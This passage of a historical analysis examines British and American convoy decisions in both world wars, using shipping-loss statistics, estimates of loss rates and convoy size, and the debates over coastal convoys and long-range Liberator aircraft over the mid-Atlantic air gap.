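| April 3 | Longhope conference recommends Scandinavian convoys | 61 | Recognizing |
| April 27 | Jellicoe approves Duff's minute | 85 | Deciding |
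| May 4 | First six American destroyers reach Queenstown | 92 | Finding resources |
| May 17 | Committee meets to design the system; the Gibraltar trial convoy arrives soon after | 105 | Integrating |
| May 24 | First regular homeward Atlantic convoy sails | 112 | Extending |
| July | Homeward trade from Gibraltar comes under convoy | 150–180 | Extending |
| By September | Outward Atlantic convoys are running | 241 at most | Extending |
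| November | Convoys begin in the Mediterranean on Admiralty orders | 273–302 | Extending |
| January 20, 1918 | Reorganized Scandinavian convoys begin from Methil | 353 | Extending |
| During 1918 | Coastal convoys around Britain complete the system | 334 or more | Extending |

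## What shipping statistics show about convoys and the cost of delay

In April 1917, the month Jellicoe approved convoys, U-boats sank about 860,000 tons of shipping, their highest monthly total of the war. Losses had been 536,000 tons in February and 603,000 in March. U-boats sank 226 ships of over 500 tons worldwide in April and 87 in September. In 1918 they rarely sank more than 300,000 tons in a month.

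Shipping losses fell as convoys spread, but the two changes did not happen at the same pace. *Appendix A Convoy System*, part of the statistical tables at the back of the British official history, includes a monthly list of the Atlantic convoys. Only 354 ships had sailed in them by the end of July, so these convoys can have contributed little to any fall in losses before August.

| Month in 1917 | Ships in Atlantic convoys | Lost in convoy or outside it |
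|---|---:|---:|
| May | 28 | 0 |
| June | 60 | 0 |
| July | 266 | 3 |
| August | 666 | 10 |
| September | 1,075 | 7 |
| October | 1,040 | 14 |
| November | 948 | 18 |
| December | 1,007 | 11 |

### Counting the ships that sailed

Showing whether ships were safer in convoy requires a loss rate, the number of ships sunk divided by the number that sailed. Monthly totals don't provide this rate, and the available counts differ in what they include.

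In the coal trade with France, 53 ships sank in 39,352 sailings, a rate of 0.13 percent. Each crossing counts as a sailing, and many lasted only a night. For convoys across the Atlantic, one count lists 154 ships lost out of 16,539, or 0.93 percent. Those losses include 16 ships that sank from natural causes and 36 stragglers. The official tables list 167 lost out of 17,082. *Atlantic Convoys*, a newspaper report of November 1918, gives 118 out of 14,968 for a slightly shorter period, and 433 out of 75,722 for all convoys.

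The widest count comes from two naval staff historians, Freddy Barley and David Waters, who studied the records after the Second World War. They counted only ships over 500 tons that U-boats sank in home waters, and found that convoys lost 257 of 83,958 ships.

| Convoys | Sailings | Ships lost | Loss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| French coal trade, 1917–18 | 39,352 | 53 | 0.13% |
| Home waters, U-boat sinkings only | 83,958 | 257 | 0.31% |
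| All convoys to October 26, 1918 | 75,722 | 433 | 0.57% |
| Atlantic, June 26, 1917, to October 5, 1918 | 14,968 | 118 | 0.79% |
| Atlantic, May 1917 to November 1918 | 16,539 | 154 | 0.93% |
| Atlantic, official tables, same period | 17,082 | 167 | 0.98% |

The official tables for the Atlantic, coal and North Sea convoys add up to about 80,000 sailings. The coal trade therefore probably makes up nearly half of Barley and Waters's total, and it pulls down their average of 0.31 percent. A ship bound from New York ran a greater risk than that.

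Barley and Waters also found that U-boats sank 1,757 ships in home waters during the unrestricted campaign, and that 1,500 of them, or 85 percent, were sailing independently. That share does not by itself show that convoys worked, because many of those ships sank before there was a convoy for them to join, and because it leaves out the independent ships that arrived safely. Suppose the Admiralty's inflated total of 2,500 voyages a week in each direction had held for the whole campaign, about 93 weeks. Subtracting the convoyed ships would leave about 380,000 independent voyages, and 1,500 losses would be a rate of 0.4 percent. Anyone using that total could have concluded that convoys made almost no difference.

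A fair comparison of convoyed and independent ships needs ships in the same trades during the same months. Pringle (1918), in *Captain Joel R. Poinsett Pringle, Chief of Staff, Destroyer Flotillas*, passed on Admiralty figures of this kind to the American destroyers in European waters. From September to December 1917, 3,003 British ships sailed in convoy on the Atlantic, Gibraltar and Dakar routes, and 0.7 percent sank in convoy. Another 302 sailed independently, and 7 percent sank. Each group lost about 21 ships, although the convoyed group was ten times as large. For all British overseas sailings, the loss rates were 0.75 percent in convoy and 5.7 percent outside it.

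These figures are the best evidence that sailing in convoy was much safer in 1917, though they cover only four months and few ships that sailed independently. They roughly match a claim in The Press (1918), just before the armistice, that losses had fallen from 10 percent of ships before convoys to about 1 percent.

### Ships that had left their convoy

Waters complained that in both wars the navy distorted its statistics by counting ships sunk after leaving a convoy as convoy losses, which made convoys look more dangerous and independent sailing safer than they were. Early in the Second World War, Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, asked about a ship lost from a Gibraltar convoy and learned that its escort had already turned back under standing orders. "Therefore the ship was not in convoy!" he wrote, and he told the staff to change its method. Waters says that Frederick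 Lindemann, the government's scientific adviser, brought the old method back some months later. Waters plainly loathed Lindemann, and his claim that the resulting losses crippled the Allied war effort is hard to test.

Of the 167 losses in *Appendix A Convoy System* for the Atlantic convoys of the First World War, 44 happened outside the convoy (after correcting a misprint in one total). Excluding these 44 lowers the loss rate from 0.98 percent to 0.72 percent.

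Someone measuring how well escorts protect ships should not count a ship torpedoed two days after its escort left, but a minister choosing between convoys and independent sailing should, because assembling, falling behind and dispersing are all part of sailing in convoy. Pringle reported that 59 ships sank in convoy in the last five months of 1917. Another 40 sank outside convoy: 13 before joining their escort, 17 within three days of dispersing, and 10 after falling out. Counting these 40 against the convoys would raise his convoy loss rate from 0.7 percent to about 1.2 percent, if the same proportions held on his Atlantic routes. Independent ships would still have sunk about six times as often.

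### Why grouping ships protected them

Hankey had argued that U-boats would have trouble finding a convoy, but he did not calculate how much trouble. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, an American study based on Second World War data, gives a way to estimate this.

A convoy is somewhat easier to see than a single ship, mainly because at least one of its ships is usually making smoke. With plausible figures for smoke and visibility, the study estimated that a submarine would sight a single ship at about 6 miles on average and a convoy of 64 at about 23. As a rough rule, it assumed that the sighting range grows with the cube root of the number of ships, n. Grouping also divides the number of things to find by n. Compared with the same ships sailing alone, the number of contacts is therefore

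n^(1/3) ÷ n = 1 ÷ n^(2/3).

By this formula, sailing 64 ships in one convoy would cut contacts to one sixteenth. Atlantic convoys in 1917 and 1918 averaged about 15 ships, which would cut contacts to about one sixth. That is close to the difference in Pringle's loss rates, although the formula is crude and could be very inaccurate.

U-boat crews noticed the change. The military history site Weapons and Warfare quotes Alfred Saalwächter, commander of *U-94*, who judged in August 1917 that a submarine was less likely to sight a convoy of seven ships than seven ships sailing separately, and that it could usually fire at only one ship in the convoy. According to another article on the site, U-boats sighted only 39 of the 219 Atlantic convoys that sailed from October to December.

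When a U-boat did find a convoy, most of the ships were out of its reach. In the American study's example, a submarine fired four torpedoes at columns of 140-yard ships from 2,000 yards to one side. Each torpedo had a range of 5,000 yards, so it could pass through about three columns, with a 44 percent chance of hitting a ship. The four torpedoes would make 1.76 hits on average and sink between one and one and a half ships. Adding columns on the far side would not increase that number, which largely answers Jellicoe's objection that a convoy was too big a target. The results for December 1917 were similar. Pringle counted 20 attacks on convoys, which sank 13 ships.

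A large convoy also needs fewer escorts per ship. Suppose n ships sail in a square block, a distance s apart. The edge that escorts have to guard is about 4 × s × √n long. If each escort can watch a fixed length of edge, the number of escorts needed grows with the square root of the number of ships, so three times as many ships need √3, or about 1.7, times as many escorts. If 20 ships need six escorts, 60 ships in one convoy need ten or eleven, whereas three separate convoys of 20 would need eighteen. In practice the saving is slightly greater, because escorts sail outside the block at a distance that does not grow with the convoy. Duff had thought of escorts as a ratio to merchant ships, which makes a large convoy seem to need too many.

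Escorts were also well placed to fight U-boats, which had to approach the convoy to sink its ships. Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's U-boats in the Second World War, lost his own boat while attacking a convoy in 1918, and an escort captured him. Waters later compared ways of using aircraft against U-boats. Aircraft escorting convoys destroyed the most U-boats per hour flown and per aircraft lost, while aircraft hunting U-boats in the open sea destroyed by far the fewest. The officers who called convoys defensive in 1917 had assumed that hunting U-boats would destroy more of them than escorting convoys would.

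An escort may have helped even without a convoy. In July 1917, according to the British Naval Staff, 105 ships with valuable cargoes passed safely under escort west and southwest of Ireland. Submarines torpedoed ten others, none of them under escort. That is a good record for the escorts, but calculating a loss rate for the valuable ships that sailed alone would also require knowing how many of them got through.

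### Appleyard, Blackett and the best size for a convoy

A naval reserve officer named Appleyard, an electrical engineer in peacetime, analyzed the defense of convoys mathematically during the First World War. The Admiralty printed his work early in 1918, but nobody acted on it. Waters found it in the Admiralty's vaults after the Second World War and thought it was the navy's first attempt at operational research, the use of data and mathematics to find out which military methods work.

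Patrick Blackett, a physicist, led operational research for the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command and then for the Admiralty. His group studied convoy battles from 1941 and 1942 and found that a U-boat making a successful attack sank one ship on average. Early in 1943 the group concluded that large convoys were safer. If a successful attack sinks about one ship whatever the size of the convoy, each ship's risk falls as the convoy grows.

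American figures in *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* follow the same pattern. The study took 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943, all with similar escorts:

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average number of escorts | Ships sunk per convoy |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 |

A ship in the largest group faced about a third as much risk as one in the smallest. There were too few sinkings to be statistically conclusive, according to the study, but the figures fit the torpedo calculation.

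In the records for 1918, Waters found that Mediterranean convoys between England and Egypt had exactly twice the loss rate of Atlantic convoys, but he could not explain it. Years later a scientist named Dawson told him that a convoy's loss rate is inversely proportional to its size. Waters went back to his files and found that the Atlantic convoys averaged 15 ships and the Mediterranean ones 7.5. He concluded that Blackett's group could have established the rule in hours, and a year earlier, if it had known about the papers in the basement.

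The official tables support only half of this. They list 38 convoys through the Mediterranean in 1918, with 552 ships in total, or about 14.5 each. These convoys had roughly double the loss rate of the other Atlantic convoys, as Waters found, but were almost the same size. Waters may have used a different set of convoys. If he used these, something about the Mediterranean explains the losses better than convoy size does. Figures from 1942 and 1943 still support the rule well, but probably no one could have proved it so quickly from the 1918 figures.

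### What else changed in 1917

To find out why sinkings fell, Waters and Barley plotted them by quarter against the number of U-boats at sea. Sinkings dropped steeply from the middle of 1917, while the number of U-boats rose to its peak at the end of the year, so a shortage of submarines was not the reason. Waters also found no explanation in the numbers of warships and aircraft or in new weapons. When he added a curve for ships sailing in convoy, it rose as sinkings fell.

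The fall in losses is weak evidence by itself that convoys worked, because merchant ships were also getting guns at the time. According to Pringle, 56 percent of ships under the British flag carried guns in April 1917 and 90 percent on January 1, 1918. He reported that torpedo attacks had stayed remarkably constant over eleven months. The decrease was mainly in attacks by gunfire, and he attributed it to the arming of merchant ships. Some of the fall in losses would therefore probably have happened without convoys. But because more U-boats were at sea, a constant number of torpedo attacks meant fewer per boat, as one would expect if the boats were having trouble finding targets.

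Comparing ships in the same months avoids this problem but not all the others. Loss rates varied widely between routes, even within the coal trade. According to the official tables, convoys between Penzance and Brest lost 39 ships in about 10,300 sailings, while those between Portland and Cherbourg lost 3 in about 7,400. The first rate is about nine times the second, although convoys on both routes mostly had a few trawlers as escorts. The Cherbourg convoys were generally smaller, so size cannot explain the difference.

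Speed matters too, because a submarine has more trouble catching fast ships. Sims explained in an August 1917 letter, published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, that convoys then took only ships of up to 12 knots. The fastest ships still sailed alone, which should have made independent sailing look safer than it was for an ordinary ship. Season and weather also affected the results. Pringle's rate for convoys rose from 0.8 percent in November to 1.1 percent in December.

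U-boats went where attacking was easier, and this is the hardest thing to allow for. Sims reported in the same letter that most losses had been among incoming ships before convoys began, and that most were now among outgoing ships, which still sailed alone. He considered this a clear demonstration that convoys worked. It did show that they protected the ships in them, but some of the U-boats that convoys had frustrated were now sinking other ships. The U.S. Naval Institute describes the same behavior throughout the Second World War, by Allied submarines as well as German ones. The independent ships in Pringle's figures may have suffered partly because everyone else was in convoy. If so, the gap between the two rates exaggerates how many ships the convoys saved overall.

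### What earlier convoys might have saved

By late 1917 about 1,000 ships a month were sailing in Atlantic convoys. If the whole build-up had started a month earlier, ships would have made about 1,000 more voyages in convoy. Multiplying those voyages by the difference between the loss rates for ships sailing alone and ships in convoy gives the number of ships the earlier start would have saved.

How much earlier the Admiralty could have started convoys is a matter of judgment. Hankey's paper reached Jellicoe in mid-February, about two and a half months before he approved convoys. By the end of March, a month before his approval, the Admiralty had good results from the coal trade. A February start could not have covered all the trade, because escorts were scarce and the United States, whose ports later supplied about 39 percent of the ships in homeward Atlantic convoys, was still neutral.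 The low and middle estimates therefore assume that convoys would have covered only half the trade in the extra time.

The middle estimate uses a difference in loss rates of 5 percentage points, about the gap in Pringle's figures for all overseas trade. The low estimate halves this, in case U-boats would have moved to other targets. The high estimate takes at face value the fall from 10 percent to 1 percent reported in The Press. Ships lost from Atlantic convoys averaged about 5,500 tons, according to the totals in *Atlantic Convoys*.

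| Estimate | Earlier start | Share of trade | Extra voyages in convoy | Difference in loss rate | Ships saved | Tons saved |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 1 month | Half | 500 | 2.5 points | 12 | 70,000 |
| Middle | 2.5 months | Half | 1,250 | 5 points | 60 | 340,000 |
| High | 2.5 months | All | 2,500 | 9 points | 225 | 1,240,000 |

The high figure is an upper limit, because it depends on escorts and American help that Britain did not have in February. The middle figure is about 40 percent of the tonnage lost in April. Avoiding that loss would have helped substantially, but it would not have ended the crisis by itself.

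Counting ships leaves out the cargo they carried. Waters pointed out that a delayed ship loses a few days, while a sunken ship delivers nothing for the rest of the war, so an early sinking loses more cargo than a late one. But convoys also reduced how much the surviving ships could carry. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* found that American coastal ships in June 1943 moved only 69 percent of what they could have moved sailing alone, because they waited for convoys to form and then sailed slowly. If 4 percent of convoyed ships and 20 percent of independent ships sank for each month at sea, convoys would deliver more cargo per month after about three months, and more in total after six or seven.

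Under the American assumptions, convoys begun in April 1917 would barely have made up for the cargo lost to their delays by November, when the authorities expected Britain to reach the limit of its endurance. The shipping experts' worry about delay was therefore more reasonable than it looks from the loss rates alone. But the American figures came from small convoys and from ships that could otherwise have sailed directly at full speed. British ships in 1917 were already losing time without convoys, as Hankey had pointed out, so convoys probably delayed them less.

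The slow build-up after April left more ships exposed than the delay before it. Between May and August 1917, 1,020 ships sailed in Atlantic convoys. At the autumn rate, about 4,000 would have. If the other 3,000 sailed independently, with a loss rate 5 percentage points higher than in convoy, about 150 more ships were sunk, two and a half times the middle estimate of losses from the late decision. Some of these losses were unavoidable because the escorts needed to prevent them had not yet arrived.

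## The Atlantic in 1942 and 1943: American convoys and long-range aircraft

On the night of January 11, 1942, the German submarine *U-123* sank the British steamer *Cyclops* off the southern end of Nova Scotia. By January 14 it had sunk a tanker in Rhode Island Sound. The Royal Canadian Navy began escorting coastal ships between St. John's and Halifax on January 16. The US Navy, which faced the same enemy on the same coast, ran its first coastal convoy on May 14.

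Both navies had escorted Atlantic convoys in 1941, and both could draw on British advice and the record of 1917. Comparing them can therefore help show how much of the American delay was a choice, though several differences between the two coasts limit the comparison.

### Two navies on one coast

Canada could start quickly because it already had most of a convoy system. Legion Magazine's *An American Blunder* describes an organization in Ottawa that had tracked and routed Allied merchant ships north of the Caribbean since 1939. When the U-boats arrived, senior Canadian officers thought it "imperative" to escort coastal shipping. They used trawlers, armed yachts and motor launches, and by March they were also running simple convoys between Saint John, New Brunswick, and Halifax.

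The Americans relied on patrols. By April 1, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, 80 small ships and about 160 aircraft were patrolling set routes between Maine and Florida, which merchant ships sailed individually. A Navy board on coastal convoys had reported in March that escorts had to be strong enough to attack submarines, and that a convoy with less protection became "a convenient target."

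From April 1 Rear Admiral Adolphus Andrews, commander of the Eastern Sea Frontier, tried a halfway measure known as the bucket brigade. Ships moved by day and spent the night in guarded anchorages about a day's sail apart. Losses slowed but continued. Convoys began running between Hampton Roads, Virginia, and Key West in mid-May, and by late August a network of connecting convoys reached into the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean.

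Losses in Canadian waters were heavy early in 1942. *The War at Sea 1939-1945*, the British official history (Roskill, 1957), counts 44 ships sunk in the Canadian coastal area in January and February. Off the American coast, U-boats sank 13 ships in the first two weeks of the campaign. In March they sank 28 in the Eastern Sea Frontier and 15 more in the Gulf and Caribbean. Legion Magazine reports that most of the ships lost off Nova Scotia were sailing alone or had come from westbound Atlantic convoys, which until May often dispersed on the Grand Banks, southeast of Newfoundland. The new coastal convoys covered only part of the traffic. A loss rate for either zone cannot be calculated from these counts without the total number of ships that sailed there.

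Canada's position improved later partly because the U-boats left. Seven medium-sized U-boats reached Newfoundland in mid-January and found well-escorted ships, better air cover and intense cold. In February they moved south of Halifax, where it was still cold and dangerous, and in March they began cruising off New York. Canadian escorts helped push them away, but so did the weather, and easier targets drew them south. If the Americans had also started convoys in January, more of the U-boats might have stayed off Canada. The traffic also differed, because the American coast carried many tankers, which the Germans especially wanted to sink. Tankers made up 57 percent of the tonnage lost off the United States and in the Caribbean in March.

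Convoys that the Canadians ran inside the American zone offer a better comparison. The Canadians began sailing convoys between Halifax and Boston in late March. By May they were also taking tankers through American coastal waters to and from the Caribbean, and they lost none, although the Germans tried to attack in groups. Roskill lists only four corvettes, small and fairly slow escort ships, on the tanker route. These convoys faced the same U-boats in the same waters and season as the American ships sailing alone. There were too few convoys to rule out luck, but they were the kind of weakly escorted convoy that the American board had warned against.

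### How many ships the Americans lost

The usual totals for the American campaign are 585 or 609 ships sunk, both about 3.1 million tons. *Beating Drumbeat* (Miller, Jappert and Jackson, 2023) takes the figure of 585 from Dönitz's memoirs and gives it as the number of ships sunk in US waters between January and July. This is a mistake, because Roskill's monthly figures for U-boat sinkings worldwide add up to exactly 585 by the end of June.

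| Month in 1942 | Ships sunk by U-boats, all theaters | Tons |
|---|---:|---:|
| January | 62 | 327,357 |
| February | 85 | 476,451 |
| March | 95 | 537,980 |
| April | 74 | 431,664 |
| May | 125 | 607,247 |
| June | 144 | 700,235 |
| **January–June** | **585** | **3,080,934** |
| July | 96 | 476,065 |

Most of these ships did sink in the western Atlantic. The U.S. Naval Institute puts losses there at 115 in May and 122 in June, or 88 percent of the world total for the two months. If the share was the same in the other months, U-boats sank about 515 ships there by the end of June and 600 by the end of July. The July estimate is close to the 609 that popular accounts usually give for a campaign lasting until about August. Cox gives over 600 for all of 1942, which is probably too low. Legion Magazine gives 6.1 million tons for the American zone that year, which is far too high, since U-boats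 sank only about that much worldwide.

Estimates of German losses differ for a similar reason. Miller and colleagues count six U-boats lost between January and July, while Cox's figure of about 22 covers the full year, including the months after American defenses had improved. On any of these counts, the U-boats sank dozens of ships for each boat they lost in the first half of the year, even though no more than about a dozen were off the American coast at once until April.

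Losses peaked in June, after the U-boats moved to the Gulf and the Caribbean. Marshall wrote to King on June 19 that "another month or two of this" would cripple American transport. Worldwide in May and June, U-boats sank 232 ships sailing alone and only 33 in convoy.

### What held the Americans back

A review in March 1942 found that the Americans had 122 of the 590 escorts they needed, while the British had 383 of 725. Many American destroyers were in the Pacific, and others were guarding the fleet or troopships. Clay Blair, a historian of the U-boat war who stresses the lack of ships, describes King as putting "military lives" ahead of military cargo. This was defensible, since a troopship could carry thousands of men.

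The Navy had helped cause the shortage. Before the war, President Franklin Roosevelt had urged it to build small craft for coastal defense, but its leaders preferred large destroyers and believed industry could build small boats quickly if they needed them. When war came, landing craft for the invasion of Europe got priority for labor, steel and engines.

Even so, the Navy was using dozens of small vessels for patrols in the spring. The British had sent 10 corvettes and 24 trawlers by the end of March, and in April they ran the Halifax convoys less often to free two more escort groups for the American coast. The Navy probably had to wait for this help before starting a full coastal system, but it could have tried convoys on one stretch of coast without it. The Canadians had been running small convoys since January.

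The Navy's doctrine made the shortage look worse. In November 1941 the Atlantic Fleet, which King then commanded, issued its first instructions for convoy escorts. They listed finding and destroying the enemy as the first task and the convoy's safe arrival as the last, whereas British instructions from April 1941 had put safe arrival first. An escort that sends ships to hunt a submarine needs enough others to stay with the convoy, so an officer following the American instructions would consider inadequate many escorts that a British officer would accept.

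Some evidence supported King's view that a weak convoy was worse than none. In September 1941 U-boats sank 15 ships from SC 42, a slow convoy with a small Canadian escort, south of Greenland. But a pack of submarines had attacked that convoy in mid-ocean. Off the American coast U-boats usually worked alone, and aircraft could force them under water. On March 19, 1942, Admiral Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, told King that weakly escorted convoys were better than none. King disagreed, and when he asked his coastal commanders, they also advised against convoys.

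In March he did set up an antisubmarine unit to study the question, and a group of civilian scientists grew out of it. Their analysis supported the British reports on convoys and began to weaken the Navy's preference for hunting submarines. The British had already reached the same conclusion after more than two years of experience. In a March review, the Admiralty called the failure of hunting forces "one of the hardest of all the lessons of the war to swallow."

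An older dispute between the Army and the Navy weakened air cover. The Army controlled nearly all land-based bombers, which had the range and speed to catch a U-boat on the surface, while the Navy was responsible for the sea. Agreements in 1931 and 1935 left the division of responsibility vague, and Army crews needed the Navy's approval to train more than 100 miles offshore. Most of them practiced bombing targets on land. After Pearl Harbor the Army lent about 50 bombers for antisubmarine patrols, but at first their crews had no radar and knew little about how to attack a submarine. According to Miller and colleagues, they flew only two patrols a day from each of three airfields. The dispute was not settled until mid-1943, when the Army handed antisubmarine air operations to the Navy.

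A coastal blackout required no escorts and no agreement about bombers. Reinhard Hardegen, the captain of *U-123*, wrote in his war diary that on the night of January 18 he saw about twenty steamships off Cape Hatteras, some with lights showing, and that he could see the dimmed navigation buoys from two or three miles away. In some places, worry about tourism delayed the blackout until May. This delay is the clearest evidence that the American authorities felt less threatened than the British. When Churchill wrote to Roosevelt about the sinkings, the president suggested that Britain reduce its imports.

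### One admiral or the whole organization

Legion Magazine largely blames King, whom it calls acerbic and anglophobic. It quotes Dwight Eisenhower's remark that the war might have ended sooner if someone had shot King. Cox answers that King was rude to everyone and had no special objection to British ideas. The best test of Cox's claim is how King treated a British idea that required no ships from him.

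In the spring of 1942 the Royal Navy sent Commander Rodger Winn, who ran its Submarine Tracking Room, to the United States. His staff combined intercepted signals, sightings and other reports to estimate where each U-boat was, so that the navy could route shipping around them. The British expected resistance to the idea of an American tracking room, but King liked it, and the US Navy quickly set one up. His willingness to copy a British intelligence office makes it unlikely that he refused convoys out of dislike for the British. The tracking room needed only a small staff and good communications, and it was as useful for hunting submarines as for avoiding them. Convoys were harder to accept because the Navy had to take ships from patrols and give up a cherished idea of what those ships were for.

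In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), the political scientist Eliot Cohen and the historian John Gooch attribute the American failure in 1942 to organization. They identify three basic kinds of military failure: failure to learn, to anticipate and to adapt (quoted in Sloan 2019). The 1942 campaign is their example of a failure to learn. Cohen and Gooch argue that the Americans had learned a great deal about British equipment and tactics but had not copied the organization that put them to use. In Britain, a single command directed escorts and aircraft together, with intelligence from a central office. The American Navy divided this work among several headquarters, and the Army had its own.

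The advice had reached Washington. Roskill, who had helped share British knowledge with the American mission in London from 1940, was confident that nothing important had been held back. The office that organized and routed convoys did not join King's headquarters until May 15, a day after the first coastal convoy sailed. Unified control took another year. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Establishment of Tenth Fleet and Focus on Antisubmarine Warfare* describes how, in May 1943, King created a headquarters with no ships to coordinate research, intelligence, training and convoy routing.

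But the U-boats had abandoned the American coast by the end of July 1942, ten months before Tenth Fleet existed. Divided authority slowed learning, but the Navy could run coastal convoys while authority was still divided. The organizational explanation is still more convincing than the personal one, because King's subordinates shared his main error and the board of March 1942 put it in writing. King is also partly to blame, because he had commanded the fleet that wrote the doctrine and could have ordered a trial of convoys.

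Canada acted in four or five days, while the United States took four months. Danger cannot explain the difference, because neither country was close to defeat that winter. Canada had a working system for controlling merchant ships, and its officers already believed in convoys. It had learned both from the British before the U-boats came.

### The gap in the middle of the ocean

As convoys spread along the American coast, Dönitz moved his U-boats back to the central Atlantic. Most land-based aircraft could protect ships only within about 450 miles of their airfields in Northern Ireland, Iceland and Newfoundland. *Britain and the Delay in Closing the Mid-Atlantic "Air Gap"* (Goette, 2005) describes the air gap between these areas as roughly 300 miles wide and 600 miles from north to south. A pack of U-boats had to stay on the surface to keep up with a convoy, so an aircraft that forced them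 to dive could save ships without hitting a U-boat.

One aircraft, the American four-engined Liberator bomber, could reach the gap and stay there for hours once mechanics had removed unnecessary equipment and added fuel tanks. Coastal Command received its first Liberator squadron, No. 120, in June 1941. According to the Hillsdale College Churchill Project, later models had a shorter range as delivered, and the supply of the original ones dwindled. *The Battle of the Atlantic, the “Air Gap,” and the Delay* (Bell, 2024) gives the new model's range as about 1,700 miles, or 2,500 after extensive modification. The modified aircraft became known as very-long-range Liberators.

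By August 1942 there was good evidence of the value of long-range aircraft. U-boats attacked Convoy SC 94 over several days, and Liberators reached it nearly 800 miles from their base on August 9. The next morning, U-boats sank four ships before the first Liberator of the day arrived. Aircraft were overhead almost continuously from noon until dusk, and no more ships sank, even though the aircraft did not damage any U-boats that day. In September Convoy ON 127, outside the range of air cover, lost seven merchant ships and a destroyer. Dönitz wrote that month that he was "gravely concerned" about more aircraft reaching the area.

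The British had recognized the gap in late 1941, and Canadian air force leaders had identified the Liberator as the right aircraft in July of that year. In November 1942 the head of Coastal Command estimated that about forty aircraft would be enough. Yet in February 1943 the Allies had only 18 very-long-range aircraft on the eastern side of the Atlantic and none on the western side.

### Bombing Germany or modifying Liberators

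The usual explanation for the delay is that the Royal Air Force wanted its bombers for Germany. In March 1942 the Air Ministry accepted the Admiralty's estimate of the aircraft needed at sea, but would supply them "in quantity though not in time." It refused to transfer bombers until they had radar, and argued that those crews could best help defeat the U-boats by bombing German industrial areas. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, called Coastal Command "merely an obstacle to victory." Admiral John Tovey, the commander of the Home Fleet, was so alarmed that he thought the Board of Admiralty should resign in protest.

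Goette accepts this explanation and believes the British could and should have avoided the crisis. Benbow (2014), in *The Admiralty, the Air Ministry and the Battle of the Atlantic, 1940-43*, agrees that resources were overstretched but argues that an avoidable misallocation of very-long-range aircraft made the crisis much worse.

Blackett's work for the Admiralty supported moving aircraft to the convoys. He calculated that a Liberator flying from Iceland saved at least half a dozen merchant ships during a service life of about thirty flights, while the same aircraft would have dropped less than 100 tons of bombs on Berlin. By early 1943 the Allies had dropped about 10,000 tons on Lorient and St. Nazaire, two French ports with U-boat bases, without getting the results they wanted.

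Blackett's figure is an average, so multiplying it by the number of missing aircraft would overstate how many ships they could have saved. By that method, forty Liberators would have saved 240 ships, but Roskill's tables show that U-boats sank 312 ships in convoy worldwide from August 1942 to April 1943, many of them far from the gap. The first few aircraft presumably went to the convoys in most danger, so each extra one would have saved fewer ships. At a quarter of Blackett's rate, forty aircraft would have saved 60 ships, or about 350,000 tons. This is consistent with Bell's view that the delay probably led to the loss of hundreds of thousands of tons of shipping.

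Bell disputes the usual explanation. Most of the Liberators that closed the gap were already in Coastal Command in the second half of 1942, so they only needed modification and nobody had to take them from Harris. When the matter came up in November, Churchill and the Air Ministry agreed to give it high priority. Bell mainly attributes the British part of the delay to poor communication and muddle among the Admiralty, the Air Ministry and Coastal Command.

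Many of these Liberators were hunting U-boats in the Bay of Biscay, which the submarines crossed on their way to and from France. The results that winter were poor, because the Germans had a receiver that warned them of the older British radar. In January 1943 crews patrolling the bay sighted fewer U-boats than ever before. During a special effort in February, aircraft sighted 18 of the about forty U-boats that crossed the bay, and sank one.

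The admirals favored these patrols too. In March, at the height of the convoy crisis, the Admiralty asked for 190 more aircraft for the bay, although the convoys needed only about forty. Officers who had criticized the Americans for hunting submarines instead of escorting ships were making a similar choice in the air. Hunting made more sense in the bay than in the open ocean because so many U-boats had to pass through it, and new radar later made the patrols much more effective.

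Bell's argument is strongest for the months after November 1942. Before then, Bomber Command's priority left Coastal Command short of every kind of aircraft, and a commander with too few for his other duties would have been less willing to send any away for modification. Bell acknowledges both the shortage and the bias toward bombing, but argues that they do not explain why Coastal Command still had only one very-long-range squadron three months after everyone agreed that it needed more.

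The Americans could also have closed the gap. They had taken strategic control of the western Atlantic in September 1941. By March 19, 1943, the US Navy had received 112 Liberators, and more than 70 were in the Pacific. At a convoy conference in Washington that month, the Canadians reported having trained crews but no aircraft. The British and American navies also had several escort carriers, small aircraft carriers built to protect shipping, but assigned none to the North Atlantic convoys before March.

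### What changed in the spring of 1943

U-boats sank 108 ships in March 1943, including 21 from two convoys, HX 229 and SC 122, whose attackers lost only one U-boat. The Admiralty staff later wrote that they had begun to doubt whether convoys could keep working as a defense. Roosevelt apparently asked where the Navy's Liberators had been during the recent losses. The Americans then agreed to a plan to provide 255 Liberators for the North Atlantic, including 120 from British allocations.

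The number of very-long-range aircraft in operation rose from 20 at the end of March to 41 by mid-April and about 50 in May. The first increase came too soon for newly promised aircraft to account for much of it, and probably owed more to modifications the British had approved in November. The March losses did lead the Americans to release aircraft they had been using elsewhere. The convoys got the Liberators they needed nearly two years after the arrival of No. 120 Squadron and about nine months after the defense of SC 94.

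In May 1943 the Germans lost 41 U-boats, and Dönitz withdrew his packs from the North Atlantic. Four groups of U-boats attacked Convoy SC 130 that month but sank none of its ships and lost five boats, two of them to Liberators of No. 120 Squadron. In the first five months of the year, U-boats sank only two ships from Atlantic convoys while antisubmarine aircraft were present.

Weather explains some of that record, because bad weather kept aircraft away from convoys and also scattered the ships. Other defenses improved at the same time. Escort carriers had arrived, the navy had formed groups of warships to reinforce threatened convoys, and codebreakers were again reading German signals. In the battle around Convoy ONS 5, warships rather than aircraft sank most of the U-boats that were lost, using radar in fog while the Germans struggled to find targets.

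The Liberators were therefore one of several causes of the victory. Roskill wrote that if Britain had lost the Atlantic that spring, historians would have blamed the lack of "two more squadrons" of very-long-range aircraft. In a later book he estimated that meeting the Admiralty's requests promptly in 1942 might have won the battle up to six months sooner. That estimate is hard to defend, because the carriers, support groups and new radar would not all have been ready by then. Two more squadrons would still have saved many of the ships sunk in the gap that winter, even if the U-boats had fought on until May.

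## Radar in Britain, Hawaii, Germany and the American fleet

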